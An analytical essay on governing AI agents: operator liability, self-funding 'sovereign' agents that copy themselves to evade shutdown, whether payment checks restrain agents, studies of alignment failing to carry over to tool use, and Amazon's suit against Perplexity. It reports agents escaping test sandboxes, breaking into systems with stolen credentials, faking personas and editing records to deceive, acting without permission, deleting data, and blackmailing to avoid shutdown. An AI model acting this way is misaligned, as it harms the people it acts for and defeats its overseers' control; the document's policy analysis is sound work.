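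Gottheimer compares this to a driver's licence for every agent in the country. The comparison is too strong if the standards are voluntary, as NIST's usually are for private companies. A licensing scheme would also have done little for Hugging Face in July, since agents that break in with other people's credentials are unlikely to present their own. The standards would have been more useful inside OpenAI, where agents used an unauthorised message board for weeks before the security leadership understood what was happening. A victim suing for negligence can cite even voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

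Hawley had not yet introduced his bill when he described it at the hearing. Neither his proposal nor the Stop Rogue AI Act had become law by early December, and any bill the current Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends in January 2027.

### Operators who cannot pay

Liability deters only people who have something to lose. Suppose an operator runs an agent with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 million a year. If a monitoring system costing $50,000 a year would remove the risk entirely, it is worth buying, since it would prevent twenty times its cost in expected harm.

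An operator with $10 billion in assets would buy the system, because it would have to pay the whole $100 million. An operator with $1 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000 a year. Buying the system would leave it $40,000 a year worse off. If victims identify the operator only one time in ten, its expected loss falls to $1,000 a year.

| Operator | Most it can lose | Expected loss per year | Does the $50,000 system pay for itself? |
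|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion in assets | $100 million | $1 million | Yes |
| $1 million in assets | $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| $1 million in assets, identified one time in ten | $1 million | $1,000 | No |

Economists call an operator with too few assets to pay damages "judgment-proof". Strict liability and punitive damages do not solve the problem, because they increase what a court can order the operator to pay but not what the operator owns. A wealthy firm can also put itself in this position by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets. The threat of prison can deter a person without money, which is an argument for the criminal part of Hawley's proposal, but that threat would have little effect on an operator who was merely careless.

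Large companies also have a limit on what they can pay, though it is much higher. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California's lawyers fear agents could disrupt power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. A long power grid failure could cause more harm than even OpenAI could pay for.

Legislators have dealt with the same problem on the roads by making drivers buy insurance. If the operator with $1 million had to hold $100 million of cover, its insurer would expect to pay out $1 million a year on average and would charge at least that much. An operator who could avoid most of the premium by spending $50,000 on monitoring would do so. Gottheimer mentioned insurance when he compared agents to cars, but his bill calls for standards on finding and controlling agents, not on paying for the damage. Insurers would have trouble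 setting a price because they have few past incidents to go on. Someone, perhaps the cloud company that rents the operator a computer, would also have to check that the operator was insured before its agent acted.

Insurance would not help a victim who cannot find the operator. Free Systems describes a hypothetical attack like July's by a Chinese open-weight model running on an anonymous server. The victim would be tempted to sue the model's developer, and fear of such lawsuits could make developers less willing to publish their best models. The lawsuits might not worry a laboratory with all its assets in China, because a victim who won in an American court would struggle to collect the money there.

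## Agents that pay for their own computing

Suppose someone releases an agent that earns its own money, rents its own computers and keeps running after that person has died or lost interest. Nobody could stop it by cancelling an account, and a court would have no operator to fine. If people can build such agents and no law can stop them, regulation would seem bound to fail.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues defined such agents in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) and argued that they are possible in the near term. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks they are inevitable (*On the Loose*, Foundation for American Innovation, September 2026).

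### What such an agent would need

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that can carry out tasks without a person watching and change its methods when conditions change. It must also be able to obtain and spend enough money or computing to keep going without a sponsor, and to move or copy itself between computers so that no single company can easily shut it down.

An agent could acquire these properties in stages. OpenClaw has at most the first, and its owner can stop it by ending the program or revoking its credentials. An agent that also funded itself would still run on one company's machine, and that company could switch it off however much money it had. If it could also start copies elsewhere, shutting down one would leave the others running. At the last stage, it would also change its methods whenever a platform blocked them.

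An agent doesn't need wishes of its own to pay for its computing. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the agent's overall goal, such as earning steady revenue, and that the agent changes only how it pursues that goal. A person could therefore set up such an agent by telling it to keep earning and then leaving it unsupervised.

Most of the components of an agent that pays for its own computing exist separately. Agents have completed paid freelance projects, including animation and architectural design. Whoever holds a cryptocurrency wallet's secret key controls its funds, so software can control money without a bank account. Programs can rent servers through an API, and agents can write and test changes to their own code.

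Doing all this together for months is much harder. Qu and colleagues point out that most tests of agents' ability to earn money set one isolated task at a time, while a self-funding agent would have to find work, deliver it, collect the money and pay its bills. Online platforms ask for identity checks and ban accounts that look automated. Strangers can trick an agent into sending its money away by planting instructions in text it reads. An agent that rewrites its methods after one bad week may also ruin methods that were working. The OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* had two of these problems in early 2026. They needed human help to set up email accounts, and they obeyed people who were not their owners.

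### Income, costs and copies

A self-funding agent survives only while its expected income covers its costs:

```
expected income ≥ model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts
```

Qu and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that earns $5 online, for example by designing a poster, and pays $0.75 in running costs. The remaining $4.25 would cover the same costs for five more copies. Two reported figures in the same paper suggest a much thinner margin. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, puts the cost of running its M2.5 model at roughly $1 an hour. An agent that ran all week at that price would spend $168 and keep $32, before paying for servers, tools and failed attempts. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different systems.

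| | Illustration by Qu and colleagues | Blog income with a model at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $5 | $200 a week |
| Running cost | $0.75 | $168 a week |
| Surplus | $4.25 | $32 a week |
| Fall in income that would wipe out the surplus | 85% | 16% |

With the blog figures, a website that cut its payments by a fifth would leave the agent unable to pay for its model, whereas with the poster figures the same cut would have little effect on the agent.

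The agent can also copy itself only if it earns more than it spends. If a copy's first week costs $168, an agent saving $32 a week needs a little over five weeks to pay for one, so a hundred such agents could start about 19 copies a week. Qu and colleagues describe a race in which the agents persist if new copies start faster than people shut copies down. If hosting companies closed a quarter of the agents every week, the group would shrink by about 6% a week and halve in about eleven weeks. With the poster figures, one agent could become six after one round of work, and the hosts would have to close five of the six to keep the number steady.

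This calculation leaves out some things that would help the agents. Hosts would probably find the clumsiest copies first, so the survivors would be harder to catch, and the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling. But a larger population would earn less per agent, since the copies would be selling the same blog posts to the same readers. Ball expects competition to push pay for online gig work down until agents earn only enough to survive, which would leave those living on such work with no money for copies.

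### Whether any exist yet

Some existing agents meet part of the definition. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The Spore.fun project lets agents reproduce and compete with one another. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes agents that hold the keys to their own wallets and run on tamper-resistant technology meant to reduce human intervention. But according to Qu and colleagues, most of these agents depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of joke cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's policy could shut them down.

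The incidents of summer 2026 involved far more capable agents. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opens its report on sovereign agents with them, according to its list of publications. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had each disclosed that agents escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. But escaping a test environment is still far short of paying for computing elsewhere. Ball notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not copy their model or look for other computers to run it on. According to Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026), the think tank argues that the next big risk is agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task.

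Sourbut (2026) draws a similar line in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. He wrote in October that AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment, and he described full escape as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". A single self-sovereign agent could be running somewhere under a false name, but a large population would be easier to detect because thousands of agents would need thousands of accounts and a steady flow of payments.

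### Ball's argument for inevitability

Ball thinks the leading models may already have the abilities that Qu and colleagues describe, and that if they don't, they soon will. Developers are unlikely to leave these abilities out, because some make agents worth paying for and others are likely by-products of making models more intelligent and better at long tasks.

Ball says that an agent with almost any long-term goal may work out that it would fail without its computing, money and credentials, and so use these abilities to protect them. Some people would also release such agents deliberately. He says he has met several who intend to, some of them wealthy. Some see the release as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can never be unsafe.

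He adds that no safeguard will cover everyone. Training a model to behave as its developer intends might keep one company's agents from seeking independence, but the methods are unreliable and nobody can impose them on every AI company. He also thinks a ban on open-weight models would fail, and suggests that people may need more of these models to defend themselves.

Ball concludes from this that no regulation will prevent self-sovereign agents, and that a full ban would do harm because it would drive agents that might do honest work into crime. He would rather give every agent a traceable identifier, let the lawful ones trade, and cut criminal ones off from the legitimate economy.

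His first step is sound about what agents are able to do, but a capable agent can still depend on the developer of its model. An agent that rents a closed model stops when the developer cuts it off, so to be independent it has to steal a model or use an open-weight one. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so this limit does little more than delay independent agents.

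Ball's claim about self-preservation has less support, though he says only that an agent "may" find it rational to protect itself. In his own example, the July break-in, hundreds of capable agents did nothing to survive a shutdown. This is weak evidence against him, because the agents were working on a test and running longer might not have helped them pass it.

Deliberate release is the hardest part of Ball's argument to answer. By the blog's figures, an agent costs less than $200 a week to run, excluding servers and tools, and one person can start it. Qu and colleagues add that the threat of legal action may not deter someone who acts from ideology or malice, particularly when launching an agent costs little. So Ball is probably right that somebody will eventually launch a self-sovereign agent, though whether it lasts will depend on its income and costs.

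A ban could still be useful even if it didn't eliminate self-sovereign agents. Qu and colleagues write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence", and they therefore expect such agents to exist whatever governments do. But most laws aim to reduce prevalence. Laws against counterfeiting have never eliminated forged banknotes, yet shops still accept cash because forgeries are rare.

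Qu and colleagues reply that rare things can matter, as early malware did. The strength of this reply depends on how much harm one agent can do. If self-sovereign agents mostly send spam or undercut freelancers, a rule that cuts their number by 90% removes most of the problem. If one agent could shut down a power grid, the remaining 10% would still be intolerable, and the grid's owner would need defences that work against any intruder.

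### Refusing computing, hosting and payment

Ball regards the cost of computing as the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI, and says other limits will have to come from human institutions. But this limit already involves institutions, because an agent without its own hardware has to rent it, usually from a company that regulators can identify. Legislators could require such companies to verify the identity of anyone who rents enough computing to run a capable model. Ball comes close to endorsing this when he says that people probably should not be able to hold an anonymous cloud account with access to large-scale computing.

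RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk, so checks on these agents would have to come early. It recommends that governments and developers share information on such threats, including by tracking computing resources. Qu and colleagues similarly suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated renting, which a cloud company could do without knowing what the rented machines are for.

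Agents can lie to get through such checks. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A host that asked only for a name and an email address would not stop such an agent. But the agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, triggered the institute's first alert, so trying to hide can also expose an agent.

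An agent could also pay a person to open the account, since some websites already let agents hire people for errands. This would get the agent past an identity check, but investigators would then have the name of someone they could question and perhaps prosecute.

Payment is harder to block at the source because no bank can close a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues consider this essential to an agent's independence. But the money is useful only if somebody accepts it. A cloud company can refuse cryptocurrency from unverified customers, and an exchange can refuse to convert it into dollars. The companies that issue the main dollar-backed digital coins can also freeze coins in a particular wallet. Qu and colleagues themselves want courts to be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds.

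They also consider giving such agents a limited legal status, somewhat like a company's, so that victims could sue the agent itself and regulators could require it to carry insurance. They think full legal personhood would be risky because people could use the agent to avoid their own liability. They would therefore keep some liability for anyone who materially enables or benefits from the agent's release.

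All these controls have gaps. A host in a country that does not cooperate may accept cryptocurrency without asking who is paying. An agent that breaks into other people's machines pays nothing for them, and in July agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. A large model is harder to keep running on stolen machines than a small program, though, because the model occupies expensive chips that their owner will probably try to reclaim.

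Decentralised networks, which spread a program over machines with no single owner, leave a more lasting gap in regulation. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, argue that an agent on such a network inherits the network's resistance to control. No single host can switch the agent off. Their analysis also suggests that a government might intervene through the people who build and maintain the systems that protect the agent, or through the connections to the ordinary economy that those systems need if the agent is to earn much.

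In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and their co-authors at Google DeepMind expect agents to develop their own economy that is highly permeable, meaning that money and goods pass easily between it and the human one. In their view, people can partly design how separate the two economies are. If banks and marketplaces refused payments from unowned agents, the agents could still trade with one another, but they would struggle to buy computing from providers who had to pay for electricity in dollars.

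### Whether a ban would push agents into crime

Ball compares a full ban to the American war on drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade worse. The comparison has some force, because if the law froze every unowned agent's money as soon as it was found, an honest agent would have nothing more to lose by stealing. An agent allowed to earn money legally would risk losing that income if it stole, and the police could concentrate on agents that still operated outside the law.

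A drug dealer still needs money to live when the law forbids his trade, but an agent that loses its income and cannot profit from crime can no longer pay for computing and stops running. A ban would thus eliminate some agents and push others into crime, and the balance would depend on how many could profit from it.

Ball's own predictions also weaken his case. He expects honest gig work to pay agents barely enough to cover their computing, and many to turn to crime because it sometimes pays better. If the agent that keeps $32 a week from its blog could make $300 a week from fraud, the threat of losing the blog would hardly deter it. The threat of losing all its money might, if its model took that risk into account, but a government can freeze the proceeds of fraud whether or not it lets honest agents trade.

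A legislator could also ban the release of self-sovereign agents without deciding what to do about those already running. The ban would apply to people, who can go to prison, and would not push any existing agent into crime. Ball accepts that deliberate release may one day be a crime. Investigators might be able to trace many early offenders by following the money, because Qu and colleagues expect the first self-sovereign agents to share their earnings with their developers.

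### Inevitability and the companies' responsibility

Ball writes that probably nothing could have prevented this outcome. One reader commented under the essay that it was outrageous for people at AI companies to keep calling the danger inevitable, as if they could stop only when somebody else made them.

Other critics make a related complaint about the word "rogue", which Ball also uses, though they were not responding to him. Techdirt calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. A critic quoted by Fortune said the agents in Anthropic's incident "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cybersecurity expert blames a similar escape on careless engineers.

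These critics are right about who was responsible for the tests, but "exactly what they were told" does not fit the July break-in, where the agents had instructions to hack but not to leave their sandbox. Ball could accept most of this. He claims that somebody will eventually produce a self-sovereign agent, which would not excuse any particular company for letting one out.

He lists three ways the first such agent might appear: an escape during training or testing, a commercial agent that breaks free, and a deliberate release. A company controls the computers in the first case and often in the second, so requiring it to isolate and monitor its agents could make both less likely. This requirement would not stop a stranger from deliberately releasing an agent, though the company may have published the model the stranger used. Martin, an expert quoted by Scientific American, sees no alternative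 to holding people accountable for what agents do, because "they're created by humans and they're tasked by humans".

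## Whether the services an agent calls already restrain it

Even an agent with no owner depends on other people's computers for most of what it needs. Desai, a professor of business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, think this dependence already restrains agents, in some ways more firmly than the law restrains human agents. They were largely replying to Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who called for control of AI agents in The Atlantic in July 2024.

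### Zittrain's warning

Zittrain explained his worries that October in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), an episode of the Lawfare podcast. He pictures an agent as having three dials. The first is how freely it turns a broad goal into its own steps. The second is how much its words can make happen outside the chat window, such as a pizza delivery or a share trade. The third is how long it keeps running without anyone attending to it.

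An agent set to run indefinitely could keep going after its owner lost interest. Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance, as people already do with domain names, and walk away. Zittrain gives the example of a curse, in which a person with a grudge puts up $500 for an agent to pose as a crowd of critics and make somebody miserable wherever their name appears online. At the dollar an hour that MiniMax quotes for its model, $500 would cover about three weeks of continuous running, and much longer if the agent ran only when the name appeared.

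Zittrain also worries about how automated systems affect one another. In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, while trading programs reacted to each other's trades. Accounts of the causes differ. Zittrain adds a simpler example from around the same time.

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. As Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, used copies started at $35.54 and the two new ones at $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the two pricing rules. A seller named profnath charged 99.83% of the price asked by its rival, bordeebook, which charged 127% of profnath's price. Each round of updates therefore multiplied both prices by the same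 factor:

```
0.9983 × 1.27 ≈ 1.268
```

With profnath's price at $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule gives a price of about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds of 27% increases bring that close to the peak of $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April, when profnath noticed. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, in which case each seller's rule made sense on its own.

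Other scenarios start with a careless instruction. An agent might order a thousand pizzas, or buy the runaway book for someone who told it to get a copy whatever it took. In the Atlantic article, as Desai and Riedl recount it, someone asks for help coping with a boring class, and the agent calls in a bomb threat.

Zittrain argues that nobody has the job of preventing damage by AI agents. An agent's actions cross from one company's systems into another's, no one keeps a list of where agents are running, and each company can treat the damage as someone else's responsibility. He wants agents to carry labels and to stop after a set number of steps.

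### What a service checks before it acts

Desai and Riedl reply that, where money changes hands, several companies already restrain agents. They accept that the law's usual threats do not work on software, but argue that the law has never restrained human agents very tightly either. A man who says he is buying on behalf of a rich client may be lying, and the seller has to take the risk or investigate. When an AI agent tries to buy something, the seller's computer can check such a claim before the sale goes through.

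An agent's request to a service has to be in the right format and carry a credential. If the request is for a purchase, the seller's system checks with a bank or card company that the payment details are valid and the buyer can pay. A single purchase may pass through several companies' computers, and any of them can reject it. An agent told to buy blueberries for at most $4 a pint can't buy them unless a shop accepts the order.

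Most of these checks are older than AI agents, because strangers have long needed ways to trade at a distance. Desai and Riedl, for example, count at least nine steps in financing an ordinary import. In 2009, one of the two men ordered DVDs from an outside seller on Amazon, and the discs never arrived. He feared that a thief had his card number, but Amazon told him that it never gives sellers the number. The same arrangement would protect a customer whose agent did the buying.

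Both of their worked examples involve Marla, the customer who wanted a phonograph. In the second, she is an absent-minded historian who signs up with a start-up's agent, Dromedary, and gives it her address, card number and credentials. She asks it to acquire any references to an obscure theory of evolutionary biology and sets no maximum price. One rare book on the subject costs $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have repeatedly raised their prices in response to each other, as happened with the fly book.

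| Step | Phonograph, $399 plus tax | Rare book, $24 million |
|---|---|---|
| Agent calls a web search API | Finds shops that sell phonographs | Finds a copy for sale at Yangtze |
| Agent calls the shops' product APIs | Receives products, sellers, ratings and prices | Makes no comparison |
| Agent consults Marla | She agrees to the purchase | It does not ask her |
| Agent calls Yangtze's purchase API | Sends her card details and credentials | Sends the product, her address and her card details |
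| Yangtze calls the bank or card company | The bank adds the debt to her account and pays Yangtze | The card company finds the price above her limit and declines |
| Yangtze calls the warehouse and shipper | The parcel leaves | No call |
| Yangtze replies to the agent | Confirmation and tracking numbers | Failure |
| Agent reports to Marla | The phonograph is on its way | It tried to buy a book and failed |

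Dromedary made every mistake that Zittrain fears, but Marla lost nothing. Neither she nor the start-up had to foresee the problem, because her card company's limit would have applied to anyone using the card. Desai and Riedl add that the attempt would probably have set off a fraud alert.

For errors too small to reach a credit limit, they point to alerts and refunds. Marla can ask her bank to alert her to any payment above $250, and usually to any purchase made without the physical card, and then ask the card company to stop the payment. If she notices the error later, she can contest the payment through a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller.

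Chargebacks and returns cost sellers money, so sellers soon want to avoid an agent that causes many of them. Shops and banks can refuse all its requests, which Desai and Riedl compare to excommunication. A company that sells a shopping agent cannot survive without shops, so it has a strong reason to reduce errors even if no regulator intervenes.

### Purchases that pass every check

A credit limit reflects what Marla can pay, which is usually far more than she wants to pay for one book. If the fly book started near $35.54, the price of a used copy, it took about 16 rounds to climb from $100 to $5,000. An agent that bought it during that climb would have overpaid badly, and a card with a $5,000 limit would have covered the purchase.

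In 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including tax and delivery, without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. His card company notified him of the purchase. Desai and Riedl say he could have cancelled it or started a chargeback, but he might have lost the dispute. Chargebacks mainly cover fraud, faulty goods and goods that never arrive, and a bank could well side with a shop that delivered exactly what the customer's own agent had ordered.

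Banks also don't check whether the agent found a good deal. Desai and Riedl imagine an agent with a $450 budget that buys a phonograph for $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. It chooses the more expensive shop because that shop pays the agent's maker a commission. Every system in the chain would approve the payment. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the client's interests first. One AI shopping service already takes a 20% commission on sales. Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to train agents to be loyal, and to have agents explain a choice before any step the user cannot reverse.

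The flash crash fits their account worst, because the harm comes from all the trades together, and every one of them can be valid when an exchange checks it alone. American exchanges now pause trading in a share whose price moves too fast, so a service can restrain this kind of behaviour too, but they adopted those pauses after the crash and under pressure from regulators. Online shops have no similar duty. Desai and Riedl mention that many agents buying hand sanitiser after a disaster could crash a website. A shop can limit how many requests each customer sends, though that does little if a hundred thousand customers each send one agent.

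### Actions that no bank has to approve

Payments are a favorable example for the argument because a company with its own money at stake checks each one, but many other actions an agent can take get no such check.

An agent that clicks through a shop's website as a person would doesn't need the shop's API. The card company's check still works because it applies to the card, whoever is using it. But the shop can exclude only agents it recognises, and Amazon has sued over a shopping agent that it accuses of posing as a human visitor.

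On many websites an agent can also do harm without making a payment that a bank could decline. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. It also describes one that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April and deleted the company's database along with all its backups.

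A valid credential helps little in such cases. It shows a service which account is making a request, and perhaps what that account may do, but not whether the account's owner wants the request made. Summer Yue's email provider had no obvious reason to stop the agent that deleted her inbox, because she had given it access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used strangers' credentials.

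An agent running on its owner's computer may not need anyone's permission to act. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw can use the terminal to get around the barriers an agent faces when it doesn't know other APIs. They answer that an agent trying to do harm elsewhere still faces logins there, and that people with some programming ability could automate most of these attacks before AI agents existed. They are right about logins, but logins don't protect an owner whose agent deletes the files on her own machine. Their second argument is weaker, because an agent lets people who cannot program do the same things.

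Speech is the other difficult case. An agent needs a telephone service to call in a bomb threat, and Desai and Riedl note that the common ones, such as Twilio, require an authenticated account. The provider therefore has some record of its customer, which could help the police afterwards. To prevent the call, however, the provider would have to screen what the agent says as well as authenticate the account.

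Sometimes the victim cannot find out whose agent it was. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a programmer recounts how he rejected an agent's code for a widely used Python library, and the agent then wrote and published an article attacking him by name. Nobody knew who owned the agent, and when the operator did come forward, calling it a social experiment, they stayed anonymous. This is close to Zittrain's curse, except that the programmer says the agent acted autonomously. Social media companies limit how fast an account can use their services, and Desai and Riedl point out that people who run large numbers of fake accounts have to work hard to keep them untraceable. Those obstacles slow down a campaign of 100,000 posts but do little to prevent one hostile article, which needs only one account.

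Desai and Riedl therefore rely on the model itself to prevent most harmful speech. The model has to write a request before any service receives it, and they consider alignment training a "strong, under-recognized barrier to rogue AI Agents".

### How far alignment training carries over

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Alignment training then changes which answers the model tends to give. In the common method, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains a second program to predict their ratings and uses its predictions to make highly rated answers more likely. In a newer variant, another model replaces the human raters. Developers usually aim for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless.

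A model trained this way will usually refuse to plan a bomb threat. Desai and Riedl argue that a user would need considerable skill to trick the model into planning one, or would have to find a model without the training. They find *Agents of Chaos* somewhat reassuring because all the malicious actions in it began with a malicious user, and many took substantial effort. But an agent can also do damage when no one means harm, as Yue's did.

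A more basic difficulty is that developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in conversation. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether six leading models of the time would also refuse to use tools for things they should not do. They gave each model simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and worded most of the requests to get round its training. One model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while calling the tools to fetch and export protected clinical data.

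Some runs included an explicit instruction to check that each action was authorised and to refuse requests that violated privacy rules. For 219 of the roughly 4,500 improper requests that came with this instruction, or about one in twenty, the model refused in words but attempted the forbidden action anyway. This rate understates the problem because it excludes cases where a model attempted the forbidden action without refusing. However, the tools were fake, and developers have since released newer models.

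*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), published in October, compared chat and action more directly. The researchers put 384 harmful requests to each of five open-weight models, once in plain chat and again with tools available, adapting the wording to mention the tools. They then calculated how often a refusal failed to carry over:

```
failure rate = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call
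               ÷ all requests refused in chat
```

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. When it had tools, about 150 of those 289 led to an unsafe call, a failure rate of 52%. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10%, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

Instructions that stressed safety helped some models more than others. Compared with neutral instructions, they cut the failure rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that accompanies refusal. When tools were available, this pattern was weaker in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. Restoring it artificially prevented only some of those calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

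These models are small or fairly old, and the newest closed models may do much better. They still matter to Desai and Riedl's argument because a determined owner can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less.

Well-chosen training can carry over further. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training them directly on cases like the test also improved their scores, but not their behaviour in separate audits. A good score on a test may therefore show only that the developer trained for that test.

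The outcome also depends on earlier training that an outsider might never see. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical alignment training but ended up with different values because the researchers had first trained them on different documents about how a model should behave. The same method substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents. But failures have continued in leading models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which they sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents.

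Alignment training thus makes harmful actions rarer, but how much rarer depends on the model, the wording of its instructions and the training method. A card company's limit doesn't depend on these things. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment included a comparable outside check, a program that blocked forbidden tool calls. The models attempted those calls just as often with the program running, but less private information leaked. That result supports Desai and Riedl's main argument about outside checks better than their reliance on training.

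### The five doubts, for payments and for everything else

For payments, Desai and Riedl largely answer the worry that an agent's actions are too open-ended to regulate. An agent may reach a shop by a route nobody foresaw, but it still has to pay, and the card company can refuse the payment without having predicted the route. Copying also matters less, because an altered copy of an open-weight model is subject to the same credit limit as a closed model. Disguise matters less because the limit applies equally to people and agents, although a shop that wants to exclude a troublesome agent still has to recognise it.

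These services only partly address the worry about speed. The card company checks each payment before money moves, however fast the requests arrive, but an agent could make fifty small purchases before its owner read the first alert. On liability, there is at least a cardholder to bill, and the card system has rules for deciding whether the customer or the shop bears a loss.

Little of this helps the members who lost their gym places, or the programmer whom an anonymous person's agent attacked. It also wouldn't stop a forgotten agent whose owner had prepaid for years of computing, because the agent would not need to present a card again. Card companies built their checks because bad payments cost them money. A booking site or database host loses much less when an agent misuses a customer's account, so it has less reason to build similar checks unless a law or contract makes it share the loss.

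## Amazon against Perplexity

Desai and Riedl rely on shops and banks to refuse an agent that causes trouble. In August 2025, Amazon tried to block an agent from Perplexity, an AI start-up, but says Perplexity released a version that got past the block within a day. Amazon sued in November. The case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on how anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

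### A shopper that looked like Chrome

The two companies first clashed in November 2024 over Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature, which placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), by Amazon's lawyer Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had settled terms.

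Perplexity then released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to buy batteries, and it works through the site's pages in her account. Amazon noticed this in early August 2025. Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, but Comet presented itself as Google's Chrome browser, and Kaba says Perplexity refused to change this.

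Amazon put up its block on 19 August. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports the complaint's allegation that Perplexity's chief business officer had falsely told Amazon that Comet was not "agentic", although the company marketed it as such. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sent Kaba's letter on 31 October. All this is Amazon's account, and no trial has tested it.

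Kaba's letter gives several reasons for wanting control over the agent. The Assistant might miss the best price, and it did not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Security researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data. Amazon had also spent money tracing and blocking the agent.

Perplexity answered that the Assistant acts for a customer who is entitled to use her own account. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it said that customers' credentials stay on their computers and never reach its servers. It also accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier.

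### When the customer agrees and the shop does not

Amazon relies chiefly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law from 1986. It is mainly a criminal statute against hacking, but victims can also sue under it. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out what Amazon has to prove:

- Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
- It did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
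- It thereby obtained information.
- The victim lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon added a claim under California's own computer-crime law, which defines access more broadly.

Authorisation is difficult here because it could come from the customer, who controls the account, or from Amazon, which owns the servers that hold it. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, faced a similar conflict in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a site that gathered people's social networks in one place, and Facebook users gave it access to their accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power carried on.

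The court held that the users' consent was no longer enough. It compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can throw him out, and the friend's permission to open the box does not entitle him to come back. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the site, and the site can withdraw its permission. Kaba's letter quotes the court's warning that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse after a site does so. That phrase describes Perplexity's conduct fairly well if the company did update Comet to defeat the block.

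The Supreme Court read the statute more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database, against his department's rules. The court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to enter the database and his purpose did not matter. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* applies the same reasoning to Comet. If Amazon would admit the agent as long as it identified itself, Perplexity has at most broken a contract condition, which is not hacking. The article adds that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to its customers, and Perplexity is a third party. This argument is weaker for Perplexity than for customers, because Amazon had told Perplexity directly to stay out.

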